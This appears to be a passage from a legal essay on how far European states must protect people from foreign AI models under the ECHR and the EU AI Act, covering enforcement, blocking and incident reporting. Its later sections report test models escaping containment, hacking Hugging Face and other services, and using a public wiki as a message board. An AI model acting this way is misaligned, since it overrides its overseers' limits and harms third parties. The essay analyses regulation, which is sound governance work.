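The test suits cyberattacks because nobody can prove that criminals blocked at one weak point would not have found another. It also rules out some complaints, because if a developer would certainly have ignored a letter from the French government, the failure to send one did not cause the patient's death. But a government that never wrote would have trouble showing that the developer was certain to ignore a letter. In *Ilaşcu*, the Court faulted Moldova for not approaching Russia, and it did not first require proof that Russia would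 have freed the men.

*KlimaSeniorinnen* also holds that each state has its own share of responsibility, which depends on what it is able to do, and that it cannot escape that share by pointing to other states, even those outside the Convention. Weak American regulation would therefore not excuse France for leaving its hospitals exposed, though France would not have to answer for America's share.

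In *Positive Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, connects the questions of knowledge and causation to a state's control over the situation. Knowledge and causation are hard to assess on their own because they depend on what officials should have noticed and what would have happened if they had acted. The more control a state has, or ought to have, the easier it is to justify holding it responsible for failing to act.

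Her account helps explain why a single AI case can contain both strong and weak complaints. A state controls almost everything that happens in its prisons, much of what happens in its public hospitals and almost nothing in a private laboratory abroad. The patient's family should therefore direct most of its case at the hospital. Her account also covers control that a state "ought to have", so a government cannot escape responsibility simply by failing to set up the inspections that would have given it control.

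### What the Council of Europe tells governments

According to the Council of Europe's handbook on AI and human rights, the duty to protect people may require states to assess the risks AI systems pose to human rights, pass specific laws, provide for sanctions and take practical steps against foreseeable risks. States must act diligently and reasonably, within their resources and capacities.

The handbook's chapter on the Convention does not mention foreign developers. Its remark about private threats outside a state's direct control is not official support for a duty to control foreign companies, although it could be read as describing a laboratory in California.

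The chapter is more helpful on procurement. It says the duty to protect people from private parties is particularly important when AI systems are deployed, because public bodies so often buy them from companies or run them jointly with companies. A French public hospital that buys an American model to sort its emergency patients has chosen to expose them to the risk. It can test the model, insist on conditions in the contract and keep a doctor in charge, and France would have little excuse if nobody had required any of this.

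### How far the comparison with imported emissions goes

The Swiss women's association won its case by sixteen votes to one on the right to respect for private and family life, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024), a press release. *KlimaSeniorinnen* is a limited precedent for imported AI, however, because the failures that the Court found were in Switzerland's own climate policy. The country had not set a national limit on its remaining emissions, such as a carbon budget, and had missed earlier targets. The judges settled that imported emissions raise no problem of jurisdiction, but they left the content of any duty mostly open and did not say what Switzerland had to do about foreign factories.

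The comparison also works better for some AI risks than for others. Swiss shoppers add to emissions abroad by buying goods made there, so Switzerland contributes to the problem and can reduce it by changing what its people buy. A hosted model that harms its users is a similar case. If a chatbot is encouraging teenagers in Lyon to kill themselves, their use of it is part of how the harm occurs, and France can restrict the service on its own market, partly through the EU's AI Act.

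It is much less true when criminals in a third country use the model to attack a French hospital, and a model that its developer uses only internally is not imported at all. The remaining danger comes from abroad and is more like the missile that hit MH17 than like Swiss emissions.

Scientific evidence and treaties also supported the women's case. The European Court of Human Rights referred to cogent evidence that climate change had already increased illness and death, and to states' own commitments to cut emissions. The Council of Europe has a treaty on AI that requires its parties to identify and reduce risks. But the treaty has no equivalent of the 1.5°C temperature goal, so a court would find it much harder to say that a state had done too little.

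### Objections

Even if France can't change an American model, it can take steps at home, such as making sure its hospitals can work without computers. A government could fairly object to a duty to control the foreign laboratory, because it has no power to do so, but that objection doesn't apply to steps it can take at home. The objection is stronger when nothing at home would help. The duty may then amount to little more than asking questions and preparing for an emergency, and it would be misleading to present this as real protection.

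Another objection is that the risk is too speculative. This is a serious problem for a claim based on a forecast that a future model will kill millions of people. Even if many experts share the forecast, judges would have to choose between competing predictions. The High Court in London faced a similar problem when campaigners challenged British climate policy under the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights reports that Mr Justice Bourne saw Britain's existing framework for dealing with climate change as an "insuperable problem" for their case, and thought his court ill-equipped to judge the details.

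In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, Switzerland had climate laws but lost because of the gaps in them, so having a law on AI is not a complete defence. Many of the dangers are also less speculative than a forecast of catastrophe. Officials can learn about attacks on hospitals from earlier incidents, their own security agencies and tests of the models. A government is less able to rely on uncertainty as the warnings become more specific.

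Victim status, the requirement that an applicant be personally affected, is hardest to establish before anyone has been hurt. People who fear a future violation can bring a case only in highly exceptional circumstances, and they need reasonable and convincing evidence, not just suspicion, that it will affect them personally. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the Court required a high intensity of exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for individual protection, because accepting everyone with an interest in stopping climate change as a victim could include virtually anybody. None of the four individual applicants qualified, even though they were all elderly women and some of them were ill.

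However, their association could bring the case without having to show that its members would have qualified individually. A group of patients might try the same with AI. The Court justified the exception by features of climate change, including the burden on later generations, and it is unclear whether it would extend the exception to AI. Governments would resist. The Swiss government rejected wider standing for associations even in climate cases, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*.

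The difficulty mostly disappears once somebody has died. Close relatives can then complain on the dead person's behalf, and the Court said expressly that its strict approach in climate cases does not affect people who have already suffered a specific loss. This helps the family in Lyon somewhat, but it is unsatisfactory for anyone who wants human rights law to prevent a disaster.

### A fatal outage in Lyon

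Suppose criminals outside France use a Californian company's hosted model to attack a public hospital in Lyon. The model finds a weakness in the hospital's remote-access software and writes code to exploit it. The hospital's computers are down for two days. An ambulance carrying a woman with a stroke has to go to another hospital, and she dies.

Eight months earlier, the same weakness had let attackers into two other French hospitals. The national cybersecurity agency had published a warning, and the software's maker had released a free fix, but the Lyon hospital never installed it. French rules required hospitals to fix serious weaknesses, but nobody checked whether they did. The Lyon hospital also had no plan for admitting emergency patients without computers.

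France knew about the weakness, knew that attackers were using it against hospitals and knew that an outage could delay urgent treatment. The family doesn't also have to show that France knew about the Californian model. Installing the fix and checking that hospitals had installed it would not have been a disproportionate burden. Both steps had a real prospect of preventing the outage, and an emergency plan had a real prospect of getting the woman treated in time.

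The Court does not treat every medical mistake as a violation of the right to life. But in *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v Portugal* (2017) it accepted that a state can be responsible when a systemic failure in hospital services deprives a patient of life-saving emergency treatment. This applies only if the authorities knew of the risk, or had reason to know, and failed to do what was necessary. The family would try to show that Lyon was such a case, and the two earlier attacks would be its best evidence.

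| What France failed to do | Could it be a breach? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Check that hospitals were fixing serious weaknesses | Yes | It knew of the danger and had the power to inspect |
| Require a plan for emergency care without computers | Yes | This was affordable and could have saved the patient |
| Tell hospitals about a weakness that its own agency had found | Yes | Only the agency may have had the information |
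| Investigate the death properly | Yes | This is a separate duty, even if nobody could have prevented the death |
| Ask the developer or the United States for help after learning that attackers were using the model | Possibly | *Ilaşcu* and *Petrović* support a duty to ask, but asking must have had some chance of helping |
| Restrict the model in France | Possibly, but unlikely here | The attackers were outside France |
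| Inspect the laboratory in California | No | France has no authority there |
| Make the United States license the model | No | France can ask but cannot compel |
| Stop an attack that used a weakness nobody knew about | Normally no | France had no specific warning |
| Prevent one technician's mistake in a well-run system | Normally no | The rules and supervision were adequate |

The family's best complaints have very little to do with AI and would be almost the same if the criminals had written the code themselves. That makes the case easier to win, but a victory might do nothing about the model, and the same attackers could use a better one against another hospital.

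The complaint about not asking for help could be much stronger on slightly different facts. Suppose the company had told the French authorities a month earlier that someone was using its model to look for weaknesses in French hospitals, and had offered to share the details. If the government had not replied, it would have ignored a specific warning and an easy way to protect people. It could not blame its lack of power over California, because it did not need that power to reply.

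France would also have to investigate the woman's death, and *Petrović* suggests that its investigators should at least ask the United States for the developer's records. France would not be at fault if the United States refused, but the family would have another complaint against France if nobody had asked.

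## What can a state do about a foreign model that its residents use online?

A European government can set conditions for doing business with people in Europe, even though it cannot license a laboratory in California. For a hosted model, these conditions are the closest equivalent to the permit that Turkish officials could have refused the rubbish tip in Istanbul. Because the developer wants European customers, a government that controls access to them has bargaining power.

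The EU's AI Act is the main example. The European Commission, rather than national governments, enforces it for the most powerful models. This makes enforcement stronger, because a company can give up the French market more easily than the whole EU market. But it also complicates any complaint to the European Court of Human Rights, because the EU is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

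### Which companies the AI Act covers

Under Article 2, the AI Act applies to every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Offering people in France access over the internet is enough, even if the provider has no office in Europe and charges nothing. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that OpenAI and Anthropic are both within the Act's scope.

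The AI Act also covers some companies that sell nothing in Europe, if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. Suppose a hospital in Lyon sends scans to an American firm, which analyses them with its own software in Boston and emails back the results. The firm has to comply even though nobody in France uses the software.

This rule probably doesn't cover a foreign developer whose model criminals use to write code that disables a hospital in Lyon, even though that code is, in a sense, output used in the EU. The rule applies to AI systems, meaning finished products such as a scan reader, and not to the general-purpose models inside them. The Act's preamble also refers to output that is intended for use in the EU, and the developer did not intend this use.

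Article 54 of the AI Act requires a non-EU company to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it offers a general-purpose model there. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. If it thinks the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives the Commission a contact inside the EU, but the representative may be a small firm that does the same job for many clients and has few assets to seize.

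A provider must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, but it does not need anyone's approval to launch. The Commission has to find a reason to object, whereas a Turkish city council had to approve a rubbish tip before it could open.

### What providers of the most powerful models must do

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. These duties would do little for a patient in Lyon. The more useful duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

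Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses in the EU. These risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The provider must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties cover much of what the European Court of Human Rights expects of a state's rules on a dangerous activity, except licensing.

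The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly by postponing its rules on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission, most of these rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems that decide which emergency patients to treat first are on the high-risk list, so a French hospital that buys one today cannot rely on these rules to make it safe. The amendments did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, although models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* made the same point about the Commission's powers while the amendments were under negotiation.

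### What the Commission can order

Article 91 allows the Commission to demand documents and information. If the answers are inadequate, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do so. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows evaluators to ask for the source code, the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and at least the same access as the provider's own employees. They can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record the evaluation.

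In theory, this solves much of the problem that European inspectors cannot enter a foreign laboratory, but they still depend on the company to let them in, and the usual penalty for refusing is a fine.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, so it needs people who can do the evaluation. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission provisionally keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it has made a preliminary finding of an infringement and there is an urgent risk of serious harm to health or safety.

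The American law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that Article 101 sets fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can also be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

A recall is the harshest of these measures, but it doesn't always protect people best. It removes the model only from the EU, whereas making the model safer may protect people everywhere.

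| Situation | The provider makes the model safer worldwide | The provider withdraws the model from the EU |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a teenager in Lyon to kill herself | Helps | Helps, unless she gets around the restriction |
| Someone in Lyon asks how to make a poison | Helps | Makes it harder to get an answer |
| Criminals in a third country attack a hospital in Lyon | Helps | Does almost nothing |
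| The hospital uses the model to find its own security weaknesses | May hinder it, if the model refuses too much | Takes the tool away |

For the hospital, a withdrawal could be worse than doing nothing, because it would take the model away from defenders but not from attackers. The Commission would do better to demand stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. This works only if the provider also uses them outside the EU, and Article 93 does not clearly let the Commission require that.

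### The first four months of enforcement

The European Commission prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to keep its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. It has been able to use those powers since 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than thirty companies received requests.

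By then the Commission had incidents at two companies to ask about. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the first incident from a company blog post.

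On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen thinks the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with actual incidents before. Regnier would not say when OpenAI had reported another incident, in which its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The date bears on whether OpenAI complied with the AI Act, which requires prompt reporting.

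In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging insufficient the documents they had volunteered, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Office's questions to leading providers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The European Commission records that the AI Act's panel of sixty independent experts held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. The Commission has also asked the two companies how many incidents there were and where they affected the EU, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

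*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. The Commission says it has only sent requests for information and is assessing the replies. Both companies' incidents happened during testing, and lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers testing, because it exempts research. That doubt matters more for models a company has not released than for those it already sells in Europe.

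Few people do this work. The evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, while McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the Office was adding 38 people. These figures may count different things, but all of them suggest that a few dozen officials are dealing with some of the richest companies in the world. According to Lawfare, a report by the Swiss think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

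### When a provider refuses to cooperate

A company with no offices, staff or bank accounts in the EU can ignore a fine at fairly low risk. Courts in EU countries must enforce the Commission's fines, but American courts have no such duty and traditionally refuse to collect other countries' penalties.

Data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition. The French authority fined it €20 million in 2022 for collecting people's photographs from the internet, and another €5.2 million in 2023 because it had not shown that it was complying. When the Dutch authority announced its €30.5 million fine in 2024, it said that the company did not seem to have changed its conduct, and that the authority was looking into whether it could hold the directors personally liable.

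In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the companies behind DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, what they did with Italians' data. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority then ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, a day after the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. A regulator that cannot enforce its orders against a developer may still be able to pressure app stores and other companies that bring the developer customers.

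The large American developers have much more business in Europe to lose, but they could still leave. In March 2023 the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later with an age check and new privacy controls. Restricting market access worked well there because OpenAI wanted to return and the changes were easy to make. If the Commission demanded something that made a model much less useful or delayed it for months, a provider might prefer to sell only older models in Europe.

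Once the Commission excludes a company from the EU market, it also loses most of its leverage over that company, which no longer has European sales to protect and has little reason to respond to the Commission's requests. This is an argument for using exclusion sparingly, particularly if the main danger comes from attackers outside Europe.

### Can a state block the model?

OpenAI blocked Italian users itself, which is fairly easy for a provider that can see roughly where its visitors are. If a provider refuses to block users, the state has to turn to others. Orders under the AI Act on general-purpose models go to the provider and do not expressly require internet companies to block anything. But EU product-safety law, which the Act applies to AI systems such as chatbots, lets authorities require that access to a website be restricted when nothing else will remove a serious risk. National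 laws offer other options.

The simplest way to block a service is to stop internet providers' DNS servers, which translate website names into numerical addresses, from looking up its name. Users can get around this in a minute or two by switching to another DNS server. Blocking the numerical address works better, but many unrelated websites may share it. Since early 2025, Spanish internet providers have blocked addresses belonging to Cloudflare, a large American hosting network, during football matches to stop pirate broadcasts, and this has also cut off access to unrelated websites.

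A virtual private network (VPN) defeats both techniques by making the user appear to be in another country. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied what software developers posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site, after ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy in 2023. Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around blocks increased.

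A hosted model is harder to block than an ordinary website because it can reach people through other companies' products. A homework app can send a French student's question to a model in California and return the answer under the app's own name, so neither the student nor her internet provider sees where it came from. The model's developer can stop this by refusing the app's requests, but the French government may not know the app uses the model.

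Blocking works best against casual use. It could protect many teenagers from a dangerous chatbot, but it wouldn't stop a determined poisoner or affect attackers abroad. Under the Court's "real prospect" test, this partial protection could be enough to make blocking a reasonable measure.

### Blocking and freedom of expression

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". A state may restrict this freedom to protect health, public safety or other people's rights, but the restriction must have a basis in law and be necessary in a democratic society. A government that blocks a chatbot to protect life can therefore face a claim in the European Court of Human Rights that the block violates Article 10.

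The leading case is *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012). A Turkish criminal court wanted to block one website that allegedly insulted the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. The website was on Google Sites, a free service for publishing web pages. The telecommunications authority said that the only way to block it was to block all of Google Sites, and the court ordered the full block. Ahmet Yıldırım, a doctoral student who kept his academic work on the same service, lost access to his own website, which had nothing to do with the case.

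The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because Turkish law did not authorise blocking a whole hosting service, and the Turkish judges had not considered whether a narrower measure would be enough or how much other material would become inaccessible. States can still block online material, but the Court required a strict legal framework that limits the scope of a ban and gives courts effective power to review it.

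Ordinary users can challenge the blocking of a service in some cases. In *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015), three law lecturers who used YouTube for their work won a case about Turkey's ban on it, which lasted from 2008 to 2010. The Court thought that no other service was really equivalent. In *Akdeniz v. Turkey* (2014), it had rejected a complaint about the blocking of two music websites, partly because the user could easily find music elsewhere. People who lose access to one of several similar chatbots seem closer to the music listener, but a researcher who can't do the same work with another model might have a case.

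The Court applied the same principles to Russia in four judgments in June 2020. In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia*, the authorities blocked the IP address of a site with cannabis-themed stories, which also blocked a publisher's news site at the same address. In *Engels v. Russia*, they made a website remove information about tools for bypassing internet filters. The Court found violations in both cases. *Engels* would be an obstacle for a European government that tried to strengthen an ineffective chatbot ban by suppressing information about VPNs.

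The Court has not ruled on blocking a chatbot, but in July 2025 a court in Ankara restricted access to some posts by Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, after it insulted President Erdoğan. If a rule made it easy to block AI on safety grounds, a government could use it just as easily to avoid criticism.

If a model gives people instructions for making poison, requiring the provider to block those answers is less intrusive than restricting access to the service. If the provider refuses, a temporary restriction on that service would be easier to defend than a permanent ban on everything the company offers. Article 10 is a weak reason for doing nothing, since asking the provider for documents or better safeguards against poisoners barely affects anyone's freedom of expression.

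### Convention states outside the EU

Nineteen of the 46 Convention states are outside the EU. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein adopt much of EU market law through a separate agreement, but the other 16 have to make their own arrangements.

The United Kingdom has the same duties to its residents under the Convention as France, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act. The government's AI Security Institute tests leading models, sometimes before their release, with the developers' agreement. British regulators have no general power like the one in Article 92 of the Act to demand a model's weights for inspection.

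Britain's nearest equivalent is the Online Safety Act 2023, which applies to foreign services with enough of a connection to the country. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and can ask a court to order internet companies or app stores to restrict access. But Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social networks and search engines, so a chatbot that neither searches the web nor lets users share content with each other could fall outside it. The government announced in February 2026 that it would close this gap. Even with the gap closed, rules about illegal content would not deal with a model that helps foreign criminals attack British hospitals.

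Ofcom has the same difficulty with overseas companies as EU regulators. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for not answering its requests for information. 4chan refused to pay, and it had already sued Ofcom in an American court.

If a developer makes a model safer to satisfy the Commission and sells the same version everywhere, patients in Britain are safer too. But the Commission cannot recall a model from Britain, and a developer that withdraws from the EU may stay in the smaller British market. The British government would also have no say in the Commission's decisions and no means of enforcing the EU's rules, so it couldn't easily rely on those rules to defend itself before the European Court of Human Rights.

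The Convention lets states choose how to meet their duties, so the United Kingdom does not have to copy the AI Act. It could do more to protect hospitals and rely on voluntary testing for the models. This approach would become harder to defend if a developer refused to let the Institute test a model that British officials already had good reason to think was dangerous.

### Could weak enforcement be a breach?

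A law is not enough if the authorities don't enforce it, as the case about Turkey's rubbish tip showed. The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), about an area near Naples where private parties, often organised criminals, had dumped, buried and burned waste for decades. Italy had criminal laws, inquiries and clean-up plans, but the Court found its response too slow and piecemeal. The Court did not require the residents to prove that the pollution had caused any particular illness.

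Having only a few dozen officials and spending four months on letters would probably not be a breach by themselves. The AI Office's powers are new, and the Court allows for limited resources and difficult technical choices. Delay would look worse if an evaluation had found that a model could disable hospitals, the provider had ignored requests to fix it, and the authorities then did nothing for a year. Reliance on what companies choose to report is another weakness. Uuk describes an open letter that says the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and urges the EU to build the capacity to check them.

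But if the Commission is at fault, the family in Lyon cannot bring a case against it in Strasbourg. It is uncertain whether they could bring one against France instead. In *Matthews v. the United Kingdom* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights held that states remain responsible for securing Convention rights after they transfer powers to a European organisation. But in *Connolly v. 15 Member States of the European Union* (2008), it rejected a complaint by a dismissed Commission official because the EU's institutions had handled the whole dispute and no member state had taken part. France would argue that a failure by the Commission's AI Office is like *Connolly*.

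France might also rely on *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), where Ireland had seized an aircraft because EU law required it to. The Court presumes that a state complies with the Convention when it only carries out such an obligation, because the EU generally protects rights to an equivalent standard. The presumption fits a government that EU law forces to act better than one that fails to act. The AI Act does not prevent France from protecting its hospitals or telling the Commission about attacks on them. It also lets national market authorities ask the Commission to use its powers over general-purpose models when their own work requires it.

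The family would therefore have a better case about what France itself failed to do. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight EU countries had told the Commission which national authority would be the single contact point for supervising AI, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites. If a country still hadn't named an authority when the Commission needed information about an attack on one of that country's hospitals, it could hardly blame the EU for the delay.

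## What can it do about a foreign model that is never offered in Europe?

A European government has much less influence over an internal model, which only its developer uses. There are no sales to prohibit, and the government may not know that the model exists. The model can still endanger people in Europe if it escapes the developer's control. In July 2026, an internal OpenAI model carried out most of a break-in at another company, affecting customers in the EU.

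### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards on several of its models to test how well they could hack, and it meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had got online by 8 July and began looking for the test's answers on other companies' systems. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, which has its headquarters in New York and an office in Paris. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and copied some private data.

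One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, but the main one was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Only a small number of employees used it, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had also got into four accounts on four other online services. The incident affected customers in the EU, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article. There are no reports that anyone was hurt.

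| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Models in training got online without permission | A team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | An alarm led staff to a hacking test, which they let continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that models had taken over one of its internal services | OpenAI's security staff |
| 11–13 July | The models broke into Hugging Face | Not OpenAI |
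| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its models were responsible | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its role | The public |

Hugging Face told law enforcement about the break-in before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI also reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which gives no date for the report. If Brando Benifei was right that the EU learned of OpenAI's role from a company blog post, the report came after that post. OpenAI itself did not know of its role until a week after the break-in, so even an immediate report would have reached Brussels that late.

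### Why access to the market gives less leverage

The European Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market, but that would have no effect on a model with no European users and would not reduce its developer's income.

OpenAI is an easier case than some developers because it sells other models in Europe and could lose a lot of money there. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is available in Europe, so OpenAI has duties under the AI Act to secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission can ask about the July break-in under those duties, and the answers will probably reveal something about the internal model too. It would be harder to justify restricting Sol in Europe just to make OpenAI handle a different model more carefully in San Francisco.

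The Commission may have less leverage over the next developer. A company could use its best model only internally and sell what the model produces, such as new drugs or software. Or the developer could be a start-up with plenty of investors and nothing on sale anywhere. A European regulator could write to such a company, but the company would have little commercial reason to reply.

### Does the AI Act cover internal models?

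Placing a model on the EU market triggers the AI Act's duties. This means supplying the model there for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service.

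Together, these provisions leave unreleased research models outside the Act, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The lawyers Braun, Vallery and colleagues had already read the research exemption this way in *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because it happened during pre-release testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say an agent that escapes during development has been put into service.

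Andrš argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Lawfare, 2026) that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act because they keep it in-house. She thinks the question is especially important because AI companies increasingly use AI to develop more AI, and much of that work happens inside the company. If the Act ignored internal models, it could miss the most capable ones while they are helping to build their successors.

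The most useful text for her side is recital 97 in the Act's preamble. It says that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties cover some internal use. A model that writes much of the code for a chatbot sold in France could well be essential to that product. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission accepts this reading and gives such internal use as an example of placing a model on the market.

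Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also argues from the recital that a provider should count as having placed its model on the market if it builds the model into an AI system and then puts that system into service. Leading developers usually build their internal models into systems, with the tools and permissions needed for real work. However, Apollo Research's reading, in *All Governances Papers*, covers a foreign developer that makes an internal system available for its own use *in the EU*. Use of a model by OpenAI employees in Dublin would fit that description much better than a test in California.

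Recital 97 has weaknesses as a basis for regulating the Hugging Face model. A recital can help judges interpret the Act, but it cannot create a duty that the articles exclude. The model was a small team's research model, so it was probably not essential to any product. The break-in may have affected people's rights, but if that is what brought the model under the Act, OpenAI's duty to test and secure it began only after it had escaped.

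A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This distinction is sensible, but the Act does not clearly make it. Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which seems to mean deliberate trials, not escapes.

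Under the present wording, the sceptics seem to be right about a research model that only employees in America use, while Andrš seems to be right about a model that helps to run or build products for Europeans. The July incident may not settle the matter, because it involved Sol, which was on the market. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) think that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

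### What a government could have known

Suppose the models had broken into the hospital in Lyon instead, and a patient had died. The European Court of Human Rights would ask what France knew or ought to have known. Turkey lost the rubbish-tip case largely because its officials had an expert report about the methane. France would have had no comparable warning between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, but the managers responsible for detecting incidents had not understood them. French officials had never seen those signs, so the Court could hardly expect them to have known of the danger.

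France would have a weaker defence the next time. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that many other companies' models would soon have comparable abilities. Every European government now knows that a model under test in another country can attack strangers' computers. This knowledge is too general to meet the *Osman* test, but it could be enough to require better protection for hospitals under the dangerous-activities duty.

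It would not tell officials which company was running a dangerous test, or when. According to Bot Mutiny, the AI Act's scientific panel told the Commission in October that many incidents may be going unreported. A government cannot be at fault for failing to learn what a foreign company has hidden from it.

The patient's family would also have trouble proving its case. In *Salman v. Turkey* (2000), the Court said it may require the state to explain a death in police custody, because only the authorities know what happened. That approach would help the family very little, since France would not have the developer's records either. The family could still use whatever evidence France did have, such as the hospital's logs and any earlier warnings from the French cybersecurity agency.

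### Requiring companies to report

A state can require companies with an office or subsidiary on its territory to report incidents, including those involving models they do not sell there. It can fine the local business if the parent company fails to report. This works only if someone in the local office knows what is happening at headquarters, so the law would have to put the duty on the whole corporate group.

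The EU's existing rule has a high threshold. A "serious incident" under the AI Act, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The events at OpenAI in May and June would probably not have qualified, although they were the most useful ones to know about, because by July a report could only explain what had already happened.

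The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, comes a little closer. It asks companies to consider near misses when they assess their own risks, as Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, but they have to report only serious incidents. The code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report, but they still decide for themselves which incidents are serious.

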